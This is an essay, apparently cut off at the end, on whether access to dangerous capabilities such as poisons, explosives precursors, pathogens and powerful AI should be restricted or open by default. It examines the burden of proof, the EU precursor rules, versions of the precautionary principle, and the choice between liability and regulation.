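# Restricted or open by default: must people prove they can be trusted before they get access to dangerous capabilities?

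## What are the two defaults, and what does each ask people to prove?

Some tools, materials and kinds of knowledge let one person do great harm, though most people who want them mean no harm. Examples include poisons, guns, cultures of dangerous germs and, lately, powerful AI models. A society needs a rule for when nobody knows whether a given person should have them. Under a *restricted default*, people don't get access until someone shows that it is safe to grant it, while under a *permissive default*, they have access until someone shows that it causes harm that justifies a limit. In most countries, prescription medicines are restricted by default and kitchen knives are mostly permitted.

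### A dilemma about lethal power

The forum post *Consequences of increased ability to kill* argues that one person can now kill a few dozen to a few hundred others, and that new technology will probably raise that number until any individual can kill millions. It describes two general ways to avoid extinction. The first is to assume that people are untrustworthy and keep the technology from them, even if they lose its benefits. The second is to find out what keeps people from wanting to kill in large numbers. One might start with societies where anyone can kill anyone at any moment, learn which social norms let people there get along, and spread those norms as the basis for giving people more lethal knowledge.

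The writer leans towards the second way, largely because of problems with the first. Secrets leak, and somebody has to watch the people who keep them. The writer expects secrecy to fail altogether eventually, since anyone able to move around the solar system and found a colony could also steer an asteroid into the Earth. Once people have that much power, the writer can think of only two stable outcomes. Either everyone dies, or everyone who has the power takes care never to use force first. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, call a strategy of never attacking first "nice", and libertarians have a political version in the Non-Aggression Principle. The writer is suspicious of this conclusion because it is close to political views they already held, and ends the post by asking for ways to tell a sound conclusion from a biased one.

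Replies to the post raise a more serious difficulty. Deterrence works on people who want to survive, but someone who wants as many deaths as possible, including their own, loses nothing by striking first. One participant answered that such people are very rare, and that discovering what produces them might make it possible to prevent it. Another pointed out that this is a different project from deterring them, but agreed that even partial success would gain time, because having fewer such people would lower the chance that one of them also has the skill to build a weapon.

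In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2017) also worries about rare people. He is responding to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is optimistic because violence has, he argues, declined over the long run. Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, while Schneier is concerned with the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. That person's power to attack seems to him to grow exponentially, while morality improves linearly. If he is right about both, destructive power must eventually overtake morality, however fast morality improves. But the two have no common unit, so this is more a metaphor than a forecast. His argument still supports the narrower point that a norm can greatly improve average behavior without changing the most dangerous person's.

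Defences may improve too. One critic of the post wrote that imagining one person with future weapons loose in today's world is like supposing that Spartacus could have conquered Rome if only he had used a tank. Anyone who can push an asteroid towards the Earth will live among people, companies and governments able to push it away. Another participant replied that the invention of nuclear weapons brought no protection against them, and that states have relied on the threat of retaliation instead. But that threat does not deter everyone. The critic also wrote that the Mongol armies and the 1918 influenza killed on a scale that modern weapons have hardly matched. But the Mongol killings took armies, so they are weak evidence about what one person can do alone.

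Someone else in the discussion wondered whether defence might be growing faster than attack. They suggested comparing the hours of skilled work needed to create a pathogen with the hours needed to design a vaccine for it, but gave no figures. The measure is sensible, though a vaccine doesn't protect anyone until it has been made and given to people.

The post's two approaches differ slightly from the two defaults, because a government can keep a technology closed and still try to change what people want. Whether norms could replace the rules altogether is a separate question. The dispute over defaults is about how a *gatekeeper*, whoever decides on access, should treat people in the meantime, when nobody can tell what they want.

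### Who loses when the evidence runs out

In law, the *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence settles nothing, and the *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, while in an ordinary civil suit the claimant usually needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A restricted default puts the burden on the applicant or the maker of the thing being restricted, while a permissive default puts it on whoever wants a limit.

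Suppose a gatekeeper finishes an inquiry and believes with probability *p* that access is safe. Under a restricted default with a standard of, say, 90%, the gatekeeper grants access only if *p* is above 0.9. Under a permissive default with the same standard for proof of harm, the gatekeeper refuses only if 1 − *p* is above 0.9, that is, if *p* is below 0.1. The outcome is therefore the same under both defaults when *p* is above 0.9 or below 0.1. Between those values, the gatekeeper refuses access under the restricted default and grants it under the permissive one. Thin evidence tends to leave *p* in this range. If both standards drop to 50%, the outcomes differ only when *p* is exactly 0.5.

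The default matters most where evidence is thin and the standard is high. An applicant who has just moved to a country may have no convictions there, no referees and no history with the material in question. With no evidence either way, the permissive default lets them in and the restricted one keeps them out. A recent conviction for bomb-making, by contrast, would probably lead to refusal under either default. A new technology also has no record, and the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about grave harm should not delay protection, is mainly useful in such cases.

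The name of a default does not determine how strict it is. Suppose a restricted default requires only a 20% probability of safety, while a permissive one allows refusal once the probability of harm exceeds 30%. When safety and harm are equally likely (*p* = 0.5), the gatekeeper grants access under the restricted default and refuses it under the permissive one. A proposal for either default is therefore incomplete unless it also states the standard of proof.

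### Safe things, trustworthy people, legitimate purposes

Someone may have to prove that the technology is safe, that the person using it is trustworthy, or that the purpose is legitimate. Much of the dispute comes from people having different ones of these in mind, as in the discussion under *Consequences of increased ability to kill*. One participant thought it inevitable that access to technologies with a risk of extinction would go only to those who "demonstrably won't use that power to destroy everyone". Another took this to be about restricting things, and asked whether it meant hiding all science books, machine tools and means of transport. The first participant was proposing controls on people, in a society that leaves the technology where it is, compels everyone with access to it to undergo regular mental checks, and alters the minds of those who appear to be a threat. The participant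 conceded that nobody could yet do this.

The evidence for each claim comes from a different source and stays valid for a different length of time. If a maker shows that a product is safe in anybody's hands, that one demonstration covers every later buyer, whoever they are. Each person must show their own trustworthiness, and may later lose it. Evidence of purpose covers even less, because someone with an honest use for a chemical this spring may have another use for it next year.

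Proving one claim also doesn't prove another. Most buyers of nearly every dangerous good are harmless, but that doesn't show how much damage the exceptions could do. A clean criminal record is weak evidence of purpose, because everyone who commits a first offence had one until then. An honest applicant with an excellent reason for wanting the material could still store it insecurely, for example in an unlocked shed.

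### The ladder from free sale to ban

Several arrangements fall between open access and no access. They differ in what the buyer has to do and in what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

| Arrangement | What the buyer must do | If the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | Pay | The sale goes ahead |
| Record of sale | Give a name, which the seller keeps | The sale goes ahead, and the police can trace it |
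| Shall-issue licence | Show that they meet fixed conditions, after which the official must grant the licence | No licence if the doubt concerns a condition; any other doubt is irrelevant |
| May-issue licence | Persuade an official who has discretion | Usually no licence |
| Ban | Nothing they could show would be enough | No sale |

The burden of proof moves to the buyer when the rules go from recording sales to requiring a licence. (John Stuart Mill recommended such records for poisons in 1859.) Moving from shall-issue to may-issue licences changes who decides what counts as proof.

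The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) combines several of these arrangements. It governs explosives precursors, which are chemicals with ordinary uses that someone could also turn into a homemade bomb. It allows their sale by default, and Article 4 forbids member states to restrict sales in order to prevent bomb-making unless the Regulation or other EU law provides for it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), in which the EU's executive body explained its draft, gives the broader principle that any chemical may be sold to the public unless the law provides otherwise.

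Article 5 then reverses the default for a short list of substances, which members of the general public may not buy, import, possess or use above set concentrations. When deciding whether to list a substance, lawmakers weigh the threat it poses, the volume of trade, and whether some concentration would still serve ordinary users while being much less useful to a bomb-maker. A member state that wants to restrict an unlisted substance needs "reasonable grounds" to believe it could be used to make explosives, and the Commission can require the state to withdraw the restriction. Public authorities thus decide once, for everybody, whether a substance is safe.

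Applicants must satisfy officials about who they are and what they want the material for. A state may license private buyers up to a second, higher concentration, and Article 6 lists what its officials must consider: a demonstrable need and a legitimate use, the availability of weaker or alternative products, the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the Union, and the proposed storage. The first two concern purpose and the third concerns the person. Storage fits this division less neatly, since it concerns whether the material would be safe with this applicant. Officials must refuse a licence if they have reasonable grounds for doubting the applicant's purpose, which requires far less than evidence that the applicant is dangerous. A licence lasts at most three years, the holder may have to show during that time that the conditions still hold, and a refused applicant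 can appeal. Above the higher concentration, private buyers cannot get a licence however trustworthy they are, because lawmakers have already judged that the risk outweighs a negligible legitimate use.

Professional users need no licence. The seller asks them for proof of identity, their trade and the intended use, judges whether the use fits the trade, and keeps the information for 18 months. A second list of chemicals stays on open sale, but here too sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, for instance when a customer cannot plausibly explain the intended use or insists on paying a large sum in cash. In a review of the earlier rules, *Application of, and delegation of power under, Regulation 98/2013* (2017), the European Commission acknowledged that the exemption for professionals rests on an assumption that they would not misuse the chemicals, or on the cost of checking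 them, and saw a possible security gap there.

That review also contains something close to a natural experiment on the burden of proof. At the start of 2017, 16 member states ran licensing or registration schemes and 12 had bans. All of them were applying the same EU regulation, which left the burden of proof open. Officials in some licensing states granted a licence unless there was a stated reason not to, while those in others refused unless there was a specific reason to grant one. The share of applications that succeeded differed greatly from state to state, but the applicants and the other criteria may have differed too, so the variation cannot all be attributed to the burden of proof.

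The 2019 Regulation narrowed states' choice by setting common criteria for licences and abolishing the option of only recording sales, which the European Commission judged neither deterred criminals nor prevented them from buying. States have since adopted stricter controls. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists a prohibition in 16 of the 27 member states and a licensing scheme in eight, one of which covers a single substance. For Austria, Germany and Spain, it names only the national law.

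It is much harder to say whether these restrictions have prevented attacks. By 2017 the quantity of precursors on the market had fallen, and some licensing states were receiving far fewer applications than in the first year, which the European Commission took as a sign that hobbyists had found substitutes. Some may have given up. Europol, the EU's police agency, had noted a decline in homemade explosives relative to guns and incendiary devices, but its 2013 report had also noted one, before the first rules applied in September 2014. In 2018 the Commission conceded that the restrictions had not been enough to stop bomb-makers. It estimated that its tighter rules would cost businesses €24 million to €83 million a year, against €25 million to €75 million saved on compliance and a reduction in crime worth "potentially up to" €500 million, for which it gave no minimum.

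## Does uncertainty about harm justify restriction?

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for restricting access by default when evidence of harm is thin. It developed in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and North Sea pollution. Lawyers have since extended it to public health and, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out, to potentially dangerous technologies in general. The principle has more than twenty definitions, and critics often attack a different one from the one supporters defend.

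### From "no excuse" to "prove that it is safe"

The most widely quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. Some thirty scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version in 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even before anyone has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

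The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a kind of threat, a level of evidence, and a remedy that follows when both are present. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto adds an even stricter version, which the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder gave in 2002.

| Version | Threat | Evidence | Remedy | Burden of proof |
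|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty is enough | Cost-effective measures | Not mentioned |
| Wingspread (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect may still be in doubt | Precautions, with no mention of cost | On the proponent, to an unstated standard |
| Blackwelder (2002) | Significant damage | Uncertainty about its nature or likelihood | A ban | On the proponent, who must show that the damage will not occur |

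The Rio version lowers the standard of proof for anyone who wants a restriction, but leaves the burden of proof on them. A government could accept it and still require regulators to show, say, a 20% chance of serious harm before they act. The claim that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction does not imply that the burden should shift to the proponent of the activity.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes one argument for requiring proof of safety in advance to the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri. Makers who may sell a product until someone proves it harmful have a reason not to look for harm, but if they must first show that it is safe, they have a reason to test it. The argument works well for makers but is much weaker for buyers, since an applicant for a gun licence cannot run a safety test on their own intentions.

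Most supporters would require the proponent to prove safety only to some threshold, although critics often assume they demand certainty, which would halt all progress. The 2002 version is an exception, because taken literally it sets a standard that no product could ever meet.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak version of the precautionary principle trivial, because everyone already agrees that action does not have to wait for absolute proof. But people have often argued as if it did. Authorities disregarded the danger of asbestos while its link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time the link was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

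### Restriction has risks too

Sunstein objects mainly to the strongest forms of the precautionary principle, which he argues in *Precautions & nature* are incoherent. As he understands them, they require regulation of every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation also creates possible risks, so a rule against all of them would forbid both allowing an activity and stopping it.

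Kaivanto details a real case of this kind, the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Industry replaced them with two families of chemicals, one that does a tenth as much damage to ozone and one that does none. Some of the substitutes turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals. Some cost many times more, which slows the spread of refrigeration, and its health benefits, in poorer countries. The substitutes also add to global warming, whereas the warming and cooling effects of CFCs roughly cancel out. A regulator who had to prevent every possible harm would have had to ban both CFCs and their substitutes, but could not have let people go without refrigerators either. The phase-out may still have been right, but showing that requires comparing the dangers.

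Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. They say his argument works only if any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle concern severe dangers, and the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. This reply is fair, but it means that uncertainty alone can no longer settle a case, because people must first establish which side's danger is worse. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower version of the principle for catastrophes.

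The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in 2006, offering a proof that the principle contradicts other requirements of rational choice. Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates and generalizes the proof. Under Peterson's first version of the principle, one should prefer the act less likely to end in catastrophe, and treat two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to do so. He combines this with a condition he calls covariance: other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better. He also assumes that one can rank all the options, and that an option with better results whatever happens is better.

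A small example produces the contradiction. Suppose a pesticide has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 60% chance of giving a poor harvest and a 39.9% chance of giving a good one. A second pesticide has the same chance of catastrophe, but a 39.9% chance of a poor harvest and a 60% chance of a good one. The second clause of the principle implies that the two pesticides are equally good, while covariance implies that the second is better. Stewart shows that the contradiction arises even without Peterson's assumptions about ranking.

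But the trouble comes entirely from the second clause, and Stewart allows that a believer in precaution might not want it. If two pesticides were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, one could choose whichever gave the better harvest. Peterson's second version of the principle has no such clause, but it conflicts with a different condition, which philosophers call Archimedean. This condition requires, roughly, that a large enough ordinary benefit can make up for a small enough increase in the risk of catastrophe. Someone who rejects it would have to turn down a cure for malaria if the cure raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves related results that show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

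Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that Peterson's assumptions were too restrictive, because the principle is mainly for cases where nobody can compare the probabilities or where the outcomes have no common measure of value. Peterson replied, and Boyer-Kassem answered in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart then relaxed the assumptions about both probability and value, and the contradictions remained. His version still requires some cases in which one act is at least as likely as another to cause a catastrophe, but it's hard to imagine a useful principle without such cases. So Peterson's argument refutes a rule that puts the probability of catastrophe before everything else, unless its supporters are willing to refuse all trade-offs, but it doesn't refute a rule that weighs catastrophe heavily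 among other things.

### Two narrower principles

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle. He begins with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is too cautious as a general rule. If one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5, maximin favors the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies it only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic, not merely imaginable. He adapts these four conditions from John Rawls, and his everyday example is buying insurance.

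This meets Sunstein's objection because it excludes cases in which caution itself could end in disaster. It also avoids Peterson's contradictions because it does not apply when good probabilities are available. However, the second condition, that people care little about what they give up by being cautious, rules out many cases. It plausibly holds for someone insuring a house, who doesn't much mind losing the premium, but not for a patient who might be cured by research on a dangerous virus. Most disputed capabilities are disputed because people care about what they could gain from them.

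People who agree about the values at stake may still disagree about which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might do nothing, and would in any case harm animals that drink there. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. If the treatment fails, the total is −17, compared with −12 if the lake dies untreated. Maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, therefore favours leaving the lake alone. Minimising regret, the difference between what one got and the best one could have got, favours treatment, because the greatest possible regret is 7 for doing nothing and 5 for adding the chemical. Hansson calls leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice, while other writers prefer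 to minimise regret because that rule gives some weight to lost benefits.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps the principle's wide scope but adds a requirement of proportionality. Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious, and the threat, the evidence and the precaution must fit one another. Proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution and also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test. To find a usable version, one starts with a safety target and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that does not also rule out the precaution.

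Suppose a precautionary rule bans a pesticide on the bare possibility of harm, and its only substitute might be harmful too. The rule bans both, so it fails. If the rule instead requires some positive evidence of harm, and only the first pesticide has any against it, the contradiction disappears. This answers Sunstein better than Gardiner's reply does, because it also works for threats well short of catastrophe. But when the evidence is equally thin on both sides, no standard of evidence will separate them, and Steel's method gives no reason to prefer restriction.

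Steel also argues from history. He reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that often there had been no regulation at all. Where there had been some, it was mostly limited, cheap and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Long delays in dealing with real dangers, by contrast, had often caused serious and lasting harm. He thinks politics produces this pattern when an influential group stands to gain now and the harm is uncertain or far away. The record supports correcting a bias towards delay, but the cases mostly concern pollution and health hazards, so they are weaker evidence about things such as guns or hacking tools, where the danger comes from a few of the users.

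### Why ruin does not average out

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish mistakes whose harm would stay local from those that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. They call the second outcome ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and can't keep playing. An insurer can cover the loss of one burnt house with premiums from thousands of others, but the good years before an extinction can't offset it, because nothing is left afterwards.

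If each exposure to a danger has an independent probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. When *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 46,000. Each exposure may look reasonable by itself, but someone who keeps accepting them will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

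If one person with the right knowledge could kill millions, each additional person who has it adds another chance of ruin. The argument that these chances eventually make ruin almost certain depends on the risk from each person staying roughly constant. If the first person posed a one in 10,000 risk and each later person posed half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in 10,000, however many people had the knowledge. Defences that improved fast enough could therefore defeat the argument.

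Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubts about a scientific model, such as a climate model, should lead to more caution, although people often treat them as a reason to ignore its warnings. The less reliable the model, the more likely extreme results are in both directions, and unexpectedly good results cannot compensate for ruin. The effect is large where a single event can outweigh all the others put together, as in a pandemic or a financial crisis. It is negligible where extreme events are practically impossible, because more uncertainty might raise the chance of ruin only from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰.

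Their other argument is less convincing. They treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But restriction can also carry some chance of ruin. It might keep a dangerous virus from the laboratory that would have found a vaccine for it. If both options have infinite expected harm, comparing their expected harms can't show which is better, and Sunstein's objection applies again. Taleb and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, warning that preventive measures can create new systemic risks. They prefer removing a dangerous activity to adding an intervention. For the virus, though, one still has to ask which policy makes ruin less likely. The cumulative argument avoids the problem of comparing infinite harms because it needs only finite numbers.

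Their principle is narrow. They would not apply it to vaccination, limited use of antibiotics, or small amounts of nuclear energy, because failures there stay local and ordinary risk management is enough. By the same reasoning, the principle would cover an engineered pathogen but not a poisoner or a gunman.

They do apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants, and this case shows how much depends on whether a technology is classified as a systemic danger. They dismiss biological expertise as largely irrelevant, arguing that nobody consults a carpenter about roulette. But whether a modified gene could spread through the world's ecosystems and wreck them is a biological question. Years of harmless cultivation would hardly persuade them either, because the absence of ruin so far does not show that ruin is impossible. That is correct about ruin in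 general, but it also means that once they have classified a technology as a systemic danger, almost nothing could reverse the classification.

### Permission by default

Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, uses "permissionless innovation" for the opposing view, that people should normally be free to try new technologies and ways of doing business without asking first. He treats it as equivalent to the proactionary principle of the philosopher Max More, who wants policymakers to "protect the freedom to innovate and progress" while planning intelligently for side effects. Elsewhere Thierer has written that innovation should continue unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a limit and sets a high standard for meeting it.

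Thierer first argues that people learn by trial and error. Engineers discover what is wrong with a design when it fails, and then make a better one. If the law forbids the attempt, they never learn how to make the product cheaper or safer. Rules written in advance also miss the harms that nobody thought of, and they go out of date. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

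The second argument concerns benefits that nobody sees. People harmed by a new product can complain about it, but people who would have gained from a product that never existed don't know what they lost. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Sunstein also thinks that supporters of precaution suffer from loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one values an equal gain, and so notice the danger more than the benefits that controls would prevent. This is a good reason to count missing benefits, but it isn't evidence that they are large in any particular case, and they are as easy to exaggerate as hypothetical disasters.

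Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have set off the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation. The resulting statutes, he says, protect established companies, which help write them, and soon become outdated because agencies find them hard to change. Legislators also cannot, in his view, gather the scattered and changing information that good rules require. He would rather leave new technologies to general laws on injury, contract, property and crime, which judges can adapt case by case.

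Dickinson admits that new legislation is sometimes sensible, but thinks the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the reasons for it. If an industry can shape rules to keep out competitors, as he argues, it can also use its influence to delay rules that would cost it money, which is what Steel found. Existing law is also limited because judges mostly deal with harm after it has happened, and they could not award damages after extinction. Whether acting afterwards is good enough depends partly on how much a screen costs and how much harm it prevents.

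### When one error is final

Trial and error requires someone who survives the error, notices it and can respond. The Wright brothers, whom Thierer cites as an example of worthwhile risk-taking, met these conditions. Even if a crash had killed them, other people would have learned from it and built a better machine. Taleb and colleagues make the same point in reply to the charge that precaution would paralyse everyone. They argue that progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes were bounded, and that a local failure, unlike a global one, provides information for improvement.

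Thierer makes an exception too. He would keep the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify, and that nuclear and chemical technologies need some limits even in civilian use. If the "or" in his list means that one item is enough, a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe justifies control, and he and Taleb's group agree more than their rhetoric suggests. But he also expects critics to prove their case by risk analysis. If they must show that a catastrophe is highly probable, the exception leaves out the rare disasters that the ruin argument is about.

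Whether uncertainty about harm justifies restriction depends partly on whether a release can be reversed. Suppose a new product is worth 10 if it is harmless and −30 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20%. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a simple cost-benefit test favours release. But if a year's testing would reveal whether it is harmful, and the delay would reduce the expected value by 1, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, because nobody would release the harmful version. If a quick recall could limit the loss to 3, however, releasing it now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, which is better than waiting.

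Quasi-option value is economists' term for the advantage of keeping a choice open until more is known, an idea that goes back to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. It favours caution only if waiting brings information. If the year's testing had revealed nothing, the delay would have meant a loss of 1. Thierer's argument is strongest here, because some faults appear only in use. The hard cases are those in which only use would reveal the fault and use cannot be undone, as with publishing the recipe for a pathogen or, some argue, the weights of a powerful AI model. The sensible response is to run a smaller trial, for instance in a sealed laboratory, which works as long as nothing escapes.

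Doing nothing may also cause irreversible harm. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a delay in cutting emissions is hard to undo. Patients can die while a regulator considers a new medicine. Ruin differs from these losses because it leaves nobody to change the policy.

Drawing on the experience of pandemics, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that waiting for better information can do orders of magnitude more harm than acting early, because the damage multiplies while the burdens of early safeguards often only add up. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can then support precaution. This argument is persuasive for an epidemic, where each case can cause several more. But if Thierer is right that each improvement makes the next one easier, the benefits lost to restriction multiply too, and someone has to estimate whether the damage or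 the lost benefits would grow faster.

### Putting a price on both mistakes

Kaivanto tries to reconcile the two camps by counting the harm from both errors a regulator can make, which are blocking a harmless innovation and allowing a harmful one. He takes the weak precautionary principle, as in the Rio Declaration, to mean that the second error must count even when the science is uncertain. The weak form of the innovation principle, which European industry has promoted since 2013, demands that regulators fully assess how their proposals affect innovation, and so count the first error. The two principles are compatible because a regulator can count both errors.

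His model comes from signal detection theory, which statisticians use to decide how strong a signal must be before one acts on it. The regulator looks at how many times likelier the evidence would be if the innovation were harmful than if it were harmless, and blocks the innovation when this ratio is above a threshold:

threshold = (probability that it is harmless ÷ probability that it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking it ÷ cost of wrongly allowing it)

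The cost of each mistake is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. Suppose an innovation is 90% likely to be harmless, but wrongly allowing it would cost 1,000 times as much as wrongly blocking it. The odds that it is harmless are 9 to 1, so the threshold is 9 × 1/1,000 = 0.009, and the regulator should block the innovation unless the evidence is at least 111 times more likely if the innovation is harmless than if it is harmful. These numbers lead to a restricted default, but reversing the costs would lead to a permissive one.

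How many harmless innovations this stops depends on the quality of the test. Under Kaivanto's formula, if the average results for harmful and harmless innovations are one standard deviation apart, about one harmless innovation in 80,000 would pass. The regulator might as well refuse at once, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If the averages are five standard deviations apart, 94% of harmless innovations pass, and only about one harmful one in 3,500 does. Better testing can therefore help innovators more than arguing about principles. When the threshold is very high, the regulator should give a green light without waiting for further evidence. Between red and green is an amber range, where the best policy is to wait and monitor.

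This answers Sunstein too, because the regulator counts the dangers a restriction creates among its costs. Nobody can decide whether precaution is justified without naming a particular measure, since a ban and a warning label have different costs. Regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product for a limited time under supervision, fit the model well because they keep mistakes small while everyone learns more about the costs.

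But the reconciliation covers only the weak forms, neither of which assigns the burden of proof. The strong forms remain incompatible because their supporters treat safety or innovation as a value that nothing else can outweigh. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups will dispute the probabilities and the size of the losses. For general-purpose AI models, he thinks nobody can even list the possible uses, let alone state the losses from a wrongful ban or a wrongful release. And if people stop trusting the science, they will regard the test as uninformative, and the slightest difference in expected losses will decide the matter for them. Those who expect greater losses from a wrongful ban will demand an end to all restrictions, while those who fear a wrongful release more will demand a shutdown.

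## When is it better to screen before access than to punish after harm?

Shops sell kitchen knives and petrol without checking what customers intend to do with them. The police and the courts get involved only if a customer hurts someone, which few do. *Screening* means checking people before they get access, and it burdens every applicant, including the great majority who would never do harm. It is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify that burden, and if the threat of punishment would not prevent the same harm with less burden.

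### Why lawsuits fail against mass harm

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, people may act without permission, but victims can sue them for harm. Under safety regulation, people must meet an authority's requirements before they act. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

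Liability often has the advantage of relying on the people who best understand the risk. A factory owner usually knows the machines better than an inspector does, and will use that knowledge to prevent accidents if they would be expensive. Liability also costs less to run when harm is rare, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must visit everyone. But an owner who could never pay the damages, or whom no victim could identify, has less reason to be careful, which makes regulation more attractive. Shavell thought existing practice was broadly sensible, since the law mostly leaves ordinary accidents to the courts and regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

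His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the mathematics. Someone spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society is best off when *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. But if victims sue only with probability *q*, a person who owns only *y* will minimise *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose a firm owns $10 million, could do $1 billion of harm, and thinks it would have only a 50% chance of being sued for that harm. It will take the care that would suit a harm of $5 million.

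Regulation is also imperfect in this model because officials can't see how much harm each person could do, so they set one standard to suit the average. Low-risk people then spend too much on care and high-risk people too little. Shavell proved that regulation is still better than liability if *q* or *y* is low enough, or if people are similar enough. The best policy often uses both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous people to exceed it. But if *q* or *y* is very low, adding liability to regulation doesn't help.

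Screening before access is usually better when the possible harm is massive. Someone with $100,000 who causes $1 billion of damage can pay for only 0.01% of it. Courts can correct for a low chance of detection by raising damages, for example by charging ten times the harm if they catch one offender in ten, but this makes it even less likely that the offender can pay. Prison deters people without money, but no court can make the sentence for killing ten thousand people a thousand times worse than the sentence for killing ten. An attacker who expects to die has no reason to fear damages or prison.

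The best argument for relying on liability for accidents rests on the factory owner's private knowledge, which is useful because the owner wants to avoid accidents. A poisoner knows their own intentions better than any official will, but won't use that knowledge to protect anyone. The argument therefore doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, except where the threat of punishment is enough to stop them.

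Makers of new products are more like the factory owner, but someone first has to discover whether the product is dangerous. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, the economists Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that can look for harms early, which lowers its chance of finishing the product, and a regulator who can investigate only once the product is on the market. Whichever of them gives up less by investigating should do most of it. That is the regulator in aerospace, where development needs scarce talent and testing methods are well established, and the firm on digital platforms. Because the regulator in the model cares more about consumers than about profits, it would ban products too often, so the best rules allow a ban without proof only when the expected harm is large.

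Those rules also lead the firm to stop looking for harm. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator will allow the product anyway, so a discovery would only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, a discovery could avert a ban, but the maximum fine would take all the profit. Arcuri argues that makers who must prove safety have a reason to test, but this is true only if they can still make money afterwards.

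### What insurance and bonds can repair

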